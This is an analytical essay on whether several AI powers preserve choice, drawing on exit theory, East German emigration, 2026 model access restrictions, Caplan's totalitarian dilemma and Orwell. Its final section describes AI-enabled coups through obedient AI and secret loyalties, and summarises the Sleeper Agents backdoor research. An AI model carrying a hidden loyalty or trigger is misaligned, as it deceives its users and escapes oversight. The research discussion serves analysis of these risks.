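A guarantee that every state keeps enough compute to remain a pole would protect governments, but not necessarily the people they rule. During the Cold War, Nicolae Ceaușescu's Romania traded with both blocs and joined the International Monetary Fund, so its government had more choice than most. But Romanians needed permission to travel abroad, and from 1983 they had to register their typewriters with the police.

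People who say that several AI powers preserve choice should specify whose choice they mean. Residents of a pole may want to leave it or use another pole's AI. Firms want to change suppliers without rebuilding their products. Countries without frontier AI of their own want to avoid depending on a single foreign power. More choice for governments can even mean less for their citizens. Chatham House warns that in a more multipolar market, some countries could advertise AI without guardrails, much as a few already sell spyware to governments that can't make their own. A ruler who wanted to monitor his critics would then have more suppliers.

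### Exit as a limit on a ruler

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways people can respond when a company or state treats them badly. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and press for change, which he called voice. When people leave, those in charge lose money or workers, and the threat of leaving gives complaints more weight.

But Hirschman saw that exit can also help a monopolist. The first to leave are often the people who would have complained the loudest, so a quieter population stays behind. He gave the example of Latin American rulers who encouraged their opponents to go into exile. Two neighbouring monopolies with an open border might exchange dissidents and carry on as before.

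Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan applied the idea to taxation in *The Power to Tax* (1980). They assumed the worst case, in which a government wants as much revenue as it can get and elections don't stop it. People's ability to move elsewhere can then partly substitute for constitutional limits on taxation, because the government loses revenue when they leave.

How much this restrains the government depends on how strongly people respond. Suppose that at a tax rate of t, the taxable base shrinks to (1 − t)^e of its untaxed size. The exponent e is larger the more readily people leave, work less or hide their income. Revenue, as a share of the untaxed base, is

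R = t(1 − t)^e

A higher rate takes more from whatever remains but drives more of it away. The slope of R is (1 − t)^(e−1) × (1 − (1 + e)t), which is zero when

t = 1/(1 + e)

| Responsiveness (e) | Rate that maximises revenue | Base that remains | Revenue, as a share of the untaxed base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80% | 67% | 53% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 20% | 41% | 8% |

The tax can represent anything a ruler takes from people, including their obedience. If they can't respond at all, e is zero and the ruler's best rate is 100%, whether the world has one pole or ten. (A real ruler would have to leave workers enough to live on.)

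A second pole helps people only if they can reach it, it would admit them, and it would treat them better than the one they live under. If every pole takes 80%, nobody gains by moving, even across an open border. Rulers could therefore weaken the option to leave by agreeing on similar terms, without closing their borders.

### East Germany before and after August 1961

East Germany shows that a ruler can stop people from leaving even when the number of poles stays the same. Between 1949 and the border closure in August 1961, West German authorities registered about 2.7 million arrivals from a country of roughly 18 million people. The arrivals included many doctors, engineers and skilled workers, and about half were under 25. More than 30,000 arrived in July 1961 alone.

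In June 1953 the Soviet leadership was alarmed that 447,000 people had left East Germany in little more than two years. It ordered the country's government to stop forcing farmers into collectives and to ease its pressure on small businesses and churches. The concessions came too late to prevent an uprising that month, which Soviet troops put down. In 1960 the East German government forced most of the remaining independent farmers into collectives, and departures rose again.

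On 13 August 1961, East Germany closed the border in Berlin. About 600,000 people got out between then and the end of 1988, most of them with permission. Average departures fell from more than 200,000 a year to a little over 20,000. They fell because East Germans could no longer leave freely, even though both blocs still existed and West Germany still welcomed anyone who arrived.

The government was also selective about whom it kept in. It let pensioners leave far more readily than workers, since it no longer had to pay the pensions of those who settled in the West. It expelled the dissident singer Wolf Biermann in 1976, and it released more than 30,000 political prisoners in return for West German payments. As Hirschman's argument would predict, the government could benefit when its critics left.

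People who cannot leave still have some influence over a ruler who depends on their work. After the Wall went up, East Germans could still work slowly and badly, and in 1963 the government began an economic reform that relied more on profits and bonuses.

### How AI could make departures cheap for a ruler

AI might remove rulers' dependence on workers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) note in *Gradual Disempowerment* that labour has received about 60% of American output for over a century. In a simple model, output is proportional to L^s, where L is the number of workers, s is labour's share of output, and everything else is held constant. A ruler who loses a tenth of the workforce loses about 6% of output if s is 60%, but only about 0.5% if s is 5%.

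| Share of workers who leave | Output lost when labour's share is 60% | Output lost when labour's share is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 6% | 0.5% |
| One-third | 22% | 2% |
| One-half | 34% | 3.4% |

At the lower labour share, about 72% of workers would have to leave to do as much damage as a tenth leaving would do today. Suppose a ruler thinks closing the free press is worth 2% of output, but expects a tenth of the workforce to leave in response. He would keep the press open at today's labour share but close it at the lower one.

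The 5% is an illustrative assumption, not a forecast. The calculation also treats all workers as equally useful, but losing a few hundred AI researchers could do a lot of damage until AI could replace them too. Other people might have much less leverage than the table implies. A state that supported residents who no longer worked would save money whenever one left, as East Germany did when pensioners left. Other poles would have the same reason not to admit them, so people could be trapped even if their own government was happy to let them go.

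Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken people's influence on the state even without an AI rebellion or a coup. Like Dean Ball, they start from the fact that rulers need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. They add that this need gave governments a reason to extend schooling and political rights, because educated workers helped them compete and motivated soldiers helped them fight. If AI removed that need, elections might continue, but a government would lose little by ignoring them.

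The paper's closest existing example is the rentier state, which relies on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes. Rulers with such income can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and have less need to listen to anyone else. Norway is a counterexample, since it was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Established institutions may therefore survive when rulers stop depending on taxpayers, but this offers little protection to people in a pole where one group already controls everything.

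Kulveit and colleagues also expect competition between states to speed up the change. A government that keeps people in charge of defence, administration or economic planning could fall behind one that hands these tasks to AI. This would give each ruler another reason to stop depending on people, even though the rivalry is supposed to protect them.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička thinks arguments of this kind leave out most of politics. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the danger but none that would slow it down. In their scenario, society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička expects people to organise, oppose one another and change course, partly because they respond to what they believe is coming. Depositors who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money, which can bring down even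 a sound bank. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a social upheaval before the technology arrived, which Jedlička calls a social singularity.

He is right that resistance could begin while rulers still need people and a strike can still stop production. His argument makes more outcomes plausible, but it doesn't show that the public would win. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but they doubt this would be enough, because companies that gain from automation could use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Resistance is most likely to succeed where people can organise freely and still do work that the economy needs. In a pole with an internal monopoly, people may already have lost the freedom to organise.

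People could also keep some power by owning capital. Kulveit and colleagues accept that shares in AI companies, redistribution or a basic income might keep people rich after their wages disappeared. A ruler would then have a reason to keep investors from leaving with their money. Someone who lived on a state payment would have no such leverage. But a ruler who controlled the security forces without human help could also confiscate the investors' shares.

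### How easily firms can switch

Companies have more exit options than residents because they can change AI suppliers without relocating. Naam expects switching to stay nearly free, but Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) describes applications that depend on one supplier's special features and are costly and risky to move to another. When OpenAI changed how programs connected to GPT-3.5, hundreds of applications faced expensive migrations.

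Brookings cites research from MIT and Georgia Tech in which closed models took about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, although open models were often cheaper and increasingly comparable. Closed models therefore earned about six times as much per unit of use as open ones. Some of that difference probably reflects better quality or service, so it doesn't measure lock-in alone.

Suppose a rival offers an equally good service for p a year, switching costs S, and the customer plans to use the service for T years. The current supplier can then charge up to

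p + S/T

before the customer gains by leaving. If the rival charges $1 million, switching costs $600,000 and the customer plans three years ahead, the limit is $1.2 million a year. If the customer spends $50,000 a year to keep a second model tested and ready, and this lowers the cost of switching to $60,000, the limit falls to $1.02 million. The spare model can therefore pay for itself without ever replacing the first.

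In June 2026, the US government barred foreigners from Fable 5, and many companies found out how ready they were to lose access to a model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order also covered the related Mythos 5 and arrived at 5:21 p.m. without details of the security concern. Khaleej Times' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

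Anthropic's older models stayed available, which limited the damage. But Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a legal note for businesses, advised companies to search internal tools, sales systems and automatic fallback settings for hidden connections to the two models. Companies that miss such connections can't replace the models quickly.

Siemens, Renault, Orange and the French data company ChapsVision told Reuters that they already used a mix of American, Chinese and European models, according to Zawya's *US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk*. For ChapsVision, sovereignty means having a credible alternative ready if a key service disappears. The consulting group Capgemini said most AI suppliers were developing alternatives to remote access because Europe was too large a market to lose, although this work was unfinished.

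Buying from several American suppliers would protect a foreign company if one of them failed or raised its prices, but much less against US government restrictions, which could affect all of them at once. The same month, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the US government's request. When the government partly reopened access to Mythos 5, it admitted only "trusted" American organisations at first.

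### How dependent smaller states are

In 2018 the investor Kai-Fu Lee predicted that some countries might have to become vassal states of the United States or China, giving up their data and obeying in return for AI that helped feed their poor. Chavez (2023), in *Vassals vs. Rivals*, thought the competition was already more open than that, but he agreed that many poorer countries were at risk. He suggested that they first buy foreign AI, learn to use it well, and develop national datasets or specialised models that others would want. That might give them bargaining power, but it would not replace a supplier that cut them off.

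A country's dependence on a supplier can be measured by how much worse its next-best option is. Suppose it gains 100 from the best American model and 85 from a Chinese open-weight model that it can run itself. Washington can then demand concessions worth up to 15 before the country is better off switching. Without an alternative, the limit rises to 100, and Lee's vassals would be close to that position. Even a somewhat inferior alternative can therefore give a small country a lot of protection.

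The Fable order showed Europeans how dependent they were. In Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*, the British politician Al Carns complains that British companies had been testing the model and hospitals piloting it. The European Commission called for stronger technological sovereignty. In *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, Reiners (2026) considers the alarm overblown. He describes the order as a hasty response to a reported way around the model's safeguards, and says the White House has less self-destructive ways to coerce its allies than shutting off its most profitable companies.

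Reiners is probably right about the motive, and the government lifted the restrictions in less than three weeks. But users still lost access to the models. Depending on a supplier can be dangerous even if the supplier doesn't intend coercion. Reiners wants Washington to guarantee access because its current policy pushes Europeans towards other suppliers.

Chinese open-weight models are the most obvious alternative. Orange compares running one on European servers to buying a painting in China and bringing it home. Once a company has downloaded the model, neither Beijing nor the developer can switch it off, and the company doesn't have to send its data abroad. In a commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Professor Qi Dapeng of the Chinese military's National Defense University presents DeepSeek's open models as the beginning of a multipolar AI order. He has an obvious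 interest in that view and gives little evidence for many of his claims, but a downloaded model still gives its owner some independence.

That independence declines with time, because an old model falls behind and its owner can't be sure of getting a new one. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warns that nobody should count on commercial companies to keep releasing open weights. He thinks Europe needs several suppliers of its own. OVHcloud's chief executive, Octave Klaba, told Reuters that only Chinese companies were still releasing impressive open models. That was an exaggeration, since Siemens also used Nvidia's Nemotron. But if the main Chinese developers stopped, many countries would lose their best alternative to American AI.

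### Efforts to restrict another pole's models

A government can also take away choice by blocking a rival country's models. Residents of China have little lawful access to the leading American models, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't serve the country and the Chinese government requires public chatbots to pass an official review. In July 2026 the American government considered restrictions of its own after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that competed with American ones on some tests.

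The dispute was partly about distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that a White House official said the government had evidence that Moonshot had improperly distilled American models. The Treasury secretary raised the possibility of sanctions. China rejected the accusation and warned that it would retaliate against any penalties.

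American startups were among the strongest opponents of a ban on Chinese open-weight AI. On 22 July, 179 of them argued that it would act as "a tax on intelligence", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump under pressure from all sides*. *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports their warning that a ban would kill hundreds of companies and hand the market to Anthropic. The startups were defending their access to cheap models, so they may have overstated the damage.

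The American labs had commercial interests too. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models while cheaper Chinese competition put pressure on their prices. OpenAI had publicly signed a letter against regulating open-weight AI. Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban on open weights and called for chip controls, action against distillation and mandatory safety tests for both open and closed models.

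Security concerns can be valid even when there are commercial motives for raising them. Developers can't monitor how people use a downloaded model, and users can remove its safeguards. A test that every model has to pass, wherever it was made, addresses this danger without necessarily reducing competition between poles. A ban on Chinese models alone would leave dangerous American ones available and remove the only foreign competition at the frontier. Americans could still choose between several domestic labs, but they would lose that choice if one company or the government controlled all of them.

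By mid-October the administration had neither banned the models outright nor placed their developers on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, describes procurement bans and new technical defences instead. Anthropic, for example, stopped users from altering the conversation history, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning. If Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation, such defences could make their next models worse, leaving customers everywhere with a weaker alternative even without an outright ban.

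### When playing suppliers off against each other has worked

In the 1950s India wanted to build a steel industry. The Soviet Union offered to finance a plant at Bhilai at 2.5% interest, and West German and British firms built others at Rourkela and Durgapur. India could use all three plants, and no supplier could take its plant back once it was running. Egypt had more trouble financing the Aswan High Dam. The United States withdrew its offer to help in July 1956, after Egypt had bought weapons from the Soviet bloc. Egypt then nationalised the Suez Canal, and Britain, France and Israel invaded. The Soviet Union agreed to finance the dam only in 1958.

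A downloaded model resembles the Indian steel plants more than a rented one does, because the supplier can't take it back. But running it still requires chips, which most countries import from companies that Washington can control. In November 2026 the American government added licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considered likely routes for smuggling to China. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that data centres abroad also have to identify their end users if they serve companies in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba. Countries that do business with both poles may therefore find it harder to buy from the stronger one.

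Europe got only part of what it wanted in 2026, when Washington asked it to join Pax Silica, an alliance for AI supply chains. According to Reiners, France dropped its objections after receiving informal guarantees that EU members would not have to copy American export controls, for example on ASML's machines. The EU also asked for guaranteed access to advanced American chips and models but did not get it. It could withhold its membership and its cooperation on equipment, but it had no equally good alternative source of frontier AI.

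China did better in 2025. Reiners writes that Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia chips because it feared that tighter controls would give Huawei the market. Huawei's chips were weaker than Nvidia's and in short supply, but Chinese companies could buy them without American permission, and Nvidia stood to lose sales if they did.

European researchers disagree about how to get similar leverage. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wants joint investment in models and chips on the scale of Airbus, the aircraft maker several European countries built together. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that Europe can compete with models like Fable 5. He would secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. A contract with an American company would not be enough, because Anthropic had to obey the order in June despite having customers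 all over the world. Europe would need a commitment from the US government, or some way to make a cut-off hurt American interests.

Building local alternatives has drawbacks beyond higher prices or weaker performance. Chatham House warns that new systems may be less secure at first than the established ones they replace. Governments might also fine companies for relying on foreign suppliers or force them to buy local products. That would make the state less dependent on a foreign pole but leave its own firms with fewer suppliers to choose from.

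## How outside examples limit a closed regime

People who can't leave a country or use foreign AI may still learn how others live, and so may the officials who will one day govern it. If some of those officials then want reform, a free society can weaken a distant dictatorship by its example. This is the best reason to think that one pole's example can correct mistakes in another, and it could help even people who live under an internal monopoly.

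### Caplan's totalitarian dilemma

In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether the totalitarian regimes of the 20th century ended within decades because such regimes always do, or because the world was lucky. He uses "totalitarian" narrowly, for a regime that tries to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants of their rulers, which takes far more brutality than staying in power. A government with a monopoly on AI might not have that aim, but it would have many of the tools to pursue it.

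His argument has four steps:

1. A closed regime lasts if each ruler passes power to someone who will keep the system going. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, but the Soviet Union and China became less brutal because of what the successors of Stalin and Mao chose to do.
2. Rival states force the regime to stay competitive, because falling too far behind them is dangerous.
3. To stay competitive, the regime has to let its future leaders see the outside world. Some of them notice that freer countries do better, and they lose faith in their own.
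4. A world government would have no rivals to keep up with and no better society for its future leaders to see, so the main cause of collapse would disappear.

In *What the Future Holds*, his 2005 summary on the economics blog Econlib, Caplan calls the conflict between the first three steps the "totalitarian dilemma". He concludes that the great technological danger is anything that solves the problem of succession, and the great political danger is movement towards world government.

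In a later Econlib post, Caplan repeats the chapter's estimate of a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will appear within the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand. The figure already accounts for the possibility that no world government ever forms. Caplan admits that it involves guesswork and says he has never lost a night's sleep over the danger.

The chapter also gives estimates for particular conditions, including two about the number of independent countries. Caplan's probability drops to 0.1% if that number doesn't fall during the next thousand years, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. If these were the only two possibilities, an overall risk of 5% would imply about a one-in-five chance of ending up with a single government. Caplan gives no figure for a world of three AI blocs, which is somewhere between the two.

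The careers organisation 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century at below 1%. Caplan allows ten times as long for such a regime to appear, so the two estimates may not be far apart.

Caplan's third step requires a better society somewhere, which matters a great deal for a world of several AI monopolies. An earlier version of 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* summarises him as arguing that totalitarianism could become far more stable under a single world government, but also if every government were totalitarian, because in both cases people would have nothing to compare their own regime with. His argument therefore depends on at least one pole not being totalitarian, and the number of countries is only a rough proxy for that.

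### How well the history fits

Some of the people who opened up the communist world had seen other systems first-hand. Alexander Yakovlev, who became Gorbachev's chief adviser on press freedom, had studied at Columbia University in New York and spent ten years as ambassador to Canada. Deng Xiaoping toured Japan and Singapore in late 1978, weeks before China began its market reforms. Singapore was hardly a liberal democracy, so a country doesn't have to be free to serve as an example, and perhaps only has to be visibly richer or better run. The example doesn't have to come from a rival either. An article for FEE, an American free-market foundation, suggests that democracy in Spain and Portugal helped to inspire its spread through Latin America in the 1980s.

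Exposure to freer countries often fails to produce reformers. Kim Jong Un went to school in Switzerland but has kept North Korea closed. Bashar al-Assad trained as an eye doctor in London and then ruled Syria by force for 24 years. China is a more serious problem for Caplan's argument because its elite had decades of contact with richer and freer countries. The political scientist Minxin Pei argues that reform there ended up reviving totalitarianism, according to Democracy Paradox's *Minxin Pei Warns China Has Descended into Totalitarianism* (2026). Foreign examples can also teach rulers how to stay in power. Soon after he took over, Xi Jinping reportedly told officials that the Soviet Union fell because nobody was man enough to resist.

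Caplan (2010) takes a similar view. He writes that the Soviet regime was most stable when it was most murderous, and that it fell because Gorbachev's generation was not evil enough to keep power. One reader replied that killing a few million more people wouldn't have made the country any richer. Another asked how someone as mild as Gorbachev could have risen through a system that should have weeded him out.

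In *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, a post in a series on George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, Caplan argues that revolutions bring bloodthirsty true believers to power, whereas an established regime attracts cautious careerists, who greatly outnumber the believers after two generations. He thinks Gorbachev was one of these careerists and didn't realise how dangerous his reforms were until only mass murder could have saved the regime.

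If regimes soften because careerists replace fanatics, a global tyranny might also soften without any outside example, which weakens the case for rival poles. But outside examples could still matter, because a ruler without strong beliefs has to decide what to change, and Gorbachev and Deng could see other countries that worked better.

The second step, that rivals force a regime to keep up, has become less reliable since 1945. In a post for Econlib (2009), Caplan himself says that Soviet communism could have lasted forever with strict internal security and nuclear weapons. North Korea has shown that a regime can fall far behind its neighbours economically and survive, as long as it has enough weapons to deter an invasion. Communist governments were often world-class at the things they cared most about, such as weapons, border guards and secret police. So a closed AI power might have to compete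 in only a few fields, and could limit its contact with foreigners to those.

### Orwell's three super-states

Orwell considered what happens when there is no better society left to see. In "You and the Atom Bomb", a newspaper essay from October 1945, he proposed that the cost of the dominant weapon shapes politics. Cheap, simple weapons such as rifles give ordinary people a chance against their rulers, while tanks and bombers favour large states. The atomic bomb seemed so expensive that only two or three powers could make it, and he expected them to agree tacitly never to use it on one another. They would then be unable to conquer each other, and the people they ruled would be unable to revolt. He thought this might produce an age "as horribly stable as the slave empires of antiquity".

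Advanced AI fits both halves of his rule. Only a few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, but many more can run an open-weight one. Whether AI strengthens rulers or ordinary people may therefore depend on how far the best publicly available models lag behind those governments keep for themselves.

In *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), Orwell describes the world he had feared, in which Oceania, Eurasia and Eastasia fight a permanent war that none of them can win. Each forbids its citizens to meet foreigners or learn their languages. The official philosophies have different names, but living conditions are much the same everywhere. The war keeps people afraid and uses up goods that might have made them comfortable, which helps all three governments stay in power. Each government has to feed its people just enough and match its rivals' weapons, but otherwise it can deny any fact it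 likes.

This stability depends on three conditions. The super-states are similar, so a citizen who did learn about the others would find nothing to envy. They are closed to one another, so almost nobody learns what life is like elsewhere. And none of them can be conquered, so a government can run its country badly without losing it to a rival.

In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Part 6*, Caplan accepts Orwell's central point that a ruler whom nobody can invade has much more freedom to misgovern, and gives North Korea as the example. He disagrees with other parts of Orwell's story. He finds it implausible that leaders reckless enough to start a nuclear war would all stop just before it destroyed them. He also thinks that fear of a foreign enemy keeps people obedient, and that keeping them poor adds little.

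He also doubts that contact with foreigners would endanger such a regime, and attributes the ban to paranoia. This is hard to reconcile with his 2008 argument that exposure brings regimes down. To reconcile the two, a reader of the post suggested that contact would do little harm in the novel, where everyone is poor, but that the real Soviet bloc had good reason to fear it because the West was richer and freer.

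Today's AI powers meet at most one of Orwell's conditions. The United States and China are probably unconquerable, since both have nuclear weapons, but their political systems are very different, and students, tourists and scientific papers still cross between them. The claim that internal monopolies are tolerable as long as there are several would allow a world much closer to Orwell's, because it doesn't require any of them to be open.

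### Europe's many states

The best historical evidence for learning between rivals comes from Europe before the industrial revolution. In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that modern economic growth could begin there only because the Roman Empire fell and no later empire reunited most of Europe for long, whereas China was reunited repeatedly. European rulers had to compete for money, skills and inventions, and none of them could suppress a new idea throughout the continent. Christopher Columbus, for example, found a sponsor in Spain after Portugal turned him down. When the Ming court ended its ocean voyages in the 1430s, its captains had no other court in China to ask for support.

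The economic historian Joel Mokyr stresses that political division was only half of the explanation. In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), he describes the Republic of Letters, a network of scholars across Europe who wrote to one another and judged each other's work. A thinker in trouble at home could find a protector or a printer elsewhere. After the Inquisition banned Galileo from publishing, a Dutch firm printed his *Two New Sciences* in Leiden in 1638. The book had readers across Europe because educated people shared languages, books and a postal service. The same number of states would have achieved much less if they had been sealed off from one another.

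The large number of states also helped. If each state independently has a 90% chance of suppressing a new idea, three states will all suppress it 73% of the time, but fifty will do so only 0.5% of the time. Early modern Europe had hundreds of more or less independent governments, so a world of two or three AI blocs would get only a small part of the same protection.

Scheidel accepts that this competition brought Europe centuries of war. By common estimates, the Thirty Years' War alone killed about a fifth of the Holy Roman Empire's population. Many of the inventions that rulers sponsored were weapons, which they later used to conquer other continents. As much fighting between states with advanced AI could do far more damage, so even if the benefits of fragmentation outweighed the harm in 1700, they may not now.

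Critics can also object to the choice of cases. Modern economic growth began only once, so there is nothing to compare it with, and any unusual feature of Europe might look like the cause. India and South-East Asia were politically divided for much of their history without industrialising. Song China developed movable type and gunpowder weapons under one large dynasty, although it had powerful rivals to the north. Defenders reply that Europe's division lasted unusually long and that its scholars were unusually well connected. That is plausible, but it means division helps only under certain conditions. The evidence that division protected dissent is better than the evidence that it caused economic growth, because historians can follow a particular banned book across a border, while growth had many causes at once.

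### What AI changes

Caplan's dilemma exists because a regime has to rely on people to inherit power, run the police, read foreign research and develop new technology. Any of these people may come to prefer another system, but AI could take over each of their roles.

AI would change succession the most. Many regimes have softened or collapsed after a dictator died, but *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) notes that AI systems would be hard to kill and could give a leadership much more continuity. 80,000 Hours describes a ruler who puts an AI system in charge of the army, surveillance and cyber defence, with orders to keep pursuing his goals after he dies.

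In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman examine whether such an arrangement could last. A constitution's meaning changes as each generation reinterprets it. An AI system that understood the founders' intentions could interpret it instead. The system's operators could store it as a digital file and restore the original whenever they suspected a running copy had drifted from it.

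Error correction keeps the file itself intact. Suppose someone stores three copies of each piece of data, and each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted between checks. If the majority version is treated as correct, an error gets through only when at least two copies are corrupted between the same two checks, about 0.03% of the time. With five copies, this falls to about 0.001%. The copies have to be in different places because majority voting doesn't protect against damage that affects all of them at once.

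Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that an institution built on AGI could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if nothing outside disturbed it. They think it could also withstand disturbances if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. They assume that someone can build an AI that reliably does what its founders intended. If the AI doesn't, a ruler might lock in goals that nobody chose. He also has to trust the system with his army while he is still alive, and it might remove him from power early.

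Surveillance could help a regime choose its human officials too. 80,000 Hours worries that better lie detection would let rulers exclude everyone but true believers. Caplan had a similar fear about genetic tests. In a passage from his chapter that he quotes in *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*, he imagines a party using them to keep out people inclined to critical thinking. Either method would counter the drift towards careerists that he thinks produced Gorbachev.

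Some evidence from China's facial-recognition industry suggests that surveillance can help a closed regime stay competitive. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied local governments' purchases of facial-recognition software. Officials bought more of it after unrest, and the software reduced later protests. The firms that won the contracts also later developed more software, including for commercial customers.

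The third change is that AI could filter what a regime takes in from abroad. From 1952 the Soviet Union had a central institute that translated and summarised foreign research, so that engineers could use the results without reading foreign journals. But it needed thousands of specialists, all of whom saw the originals. An AI system could read everything that foreigners publish and pass on a chip design or a vaccine without revealing anything about how its inventors live. If AI also did the research, as Kokotajlo expects, even fewer people would need access to foreign ideas. A regime could then catch up technologically without exposing its future leaders to those ideas, and Caplan's third step would fail.

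Imported AI might have the opposite effect. A model trained on much of the world's writing contains many foreign ideas, and it can explain them in any language to someone who has never met a foreigner. Developers can train a model to avoid forbidden subjects, but users often find ways around this. A closed regime would be safer with models trained only on approved text, but these would probably be less capable. The regime could therefore again have to choose between capability and control, at least until it could reliably remove dangerous ideas from a model without damaging its useful knowledge.

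*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, for three reasons. The technology crosses borders even where the security police are strong. An autonomous AI agent can break the law or work against the regime, and threats of punishment do not deter it. AI will also put many people out of work and make them angry at the government. The first two reasons are strongest if AI remains hard to control, but in that case a dictator's loss of control might benefit the AI systems rather than his subjects. The third is limited because unemployed people cannot put pressure on the government by threatening to strike.

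### Several locked-in poles compared with one

Even if AI let every bloc close itself off and no free society remained, people in three such blocs would still have some advantages over people under a single world regime.

Having several closed regimes instead of one gives lock-in more chances to fail. If each new ruler has a chance h of being a reformer, a regime stays closed through n successions with probability (1 − h)ⁿ. If k regimes are independent, all of them stay closed with probability (1 − h)ᵏⁿ. With a new ruler every 25 years, each regime goes through 40 successions in a thousand years.

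| Chance that a new ruler is a reformer | One regime stays closed for 1,000 years | All three regimes stay closed for 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.0003% |
| 1% | 67% | 30% |
| 0.1% | 96% | 89% |

If power still passes to human heirs, as it does today, a world with one closed regime is unlikely to stay closed for a thousand years, and so is a world with three. If each succession had a 1% chance of producing a reformer, having three regimes would make a big difference. If AI pushed that chance down to 0.1%, three regimes would still be about three times as likely as one to produce a reformer, but people would probably wait more than a thousand years in either case. Better lock-in technology therefore removes much of the benefit of having several powers.

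The regimes might also be less independent than the formula assumes. If all three used similar AI to control their officials, a single flaw could open them all to reform, while a system that worked in one could keep them all closed. If one bloc did reform, it would become the outside example that the others lacked, giving them a reason to crush it, as the Soviet Union and its allies crushed the Prague Spring in Czechoslovakia in 1968. The regimes might also have agreed beforehand to keep one another in power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that advanced AI could let people make binding commitments that last indefinitely, so such an agreement might be much harder to break than past ones.

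Another advantage is that a closed regime can fall to an enemy that is no freer than itself. Vietnam was a one-party communist state when it invaded Cambodia and removed the Khmer Rouge in January 1979. The Khmer Rouge had killed about a quarter of the population in under four years, and the government Vietnam installed was repressive but far less murderous. A single world regime would never face such an invasion. Blocs with nuclear weapons might not face one either, because their weapons would deter anyone from invading to remove their governments.

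Officials may also copy another bloc that lets its people start businesses or read foreign novels and does well, even if they don't want freedom for its own sake. Deng learned from Singapore in much this way. Even so, three tyrannies are a poor substitute for one society that outsiders can see is clearly better to live in. If the two AI powers are the United States and China, which already has one ruling party, much depends on whether the United States remains such a society.

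## How power gathers inside a bloc

If a small group used AI to take control of the United States government, the country's foreign rivals would still exist, but they could do little to help Americans. Anyone who accepts a monopoly on power inside each bloc, as long as there are several blocs, has to explain what would keep each one from becoming a dictatorship.

A coup is the most obvious danger, but a government might also merge all the AI projects in its bloc, or the leading state might increase its control over the other members. Competition with other blocs could encourage both.

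### Coups that need few people

In August 1991, officers of a KGB special unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Gorbachev collapsed within three days. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Commanders held back from dragging legislators out, and the legislators voted to end martial law less than three hours after it began.

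In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and the Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this protection. One danger is an AI workforce that obeys whoever runs an institution. Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders to obey, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 obey is 12%. If obedient AI systems take over 15 of the posts, the chance that the remaining five people all obey is 59%. Real commanders also watch one another, so one public refusal can set off more, but an AI system that always obeys will never start such a chain.

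A second danger is a secret loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve its users but works for someone else. A few insiders at a company could train a model this way and sell it to the government. As AI took over more of AI research, the model could pass the loyalty on to its successors. If those included the systems that run weapons, the insiders would control military force without having to recruit soldiers.

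In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The hidden behaviour survived standard safety training, and training against examples that triggered it taught some models to hide it better. The researchers planted the behaviour themselves, so the experiment is evidence that a secret loyalty could survive safety training, but not that any company has created one.

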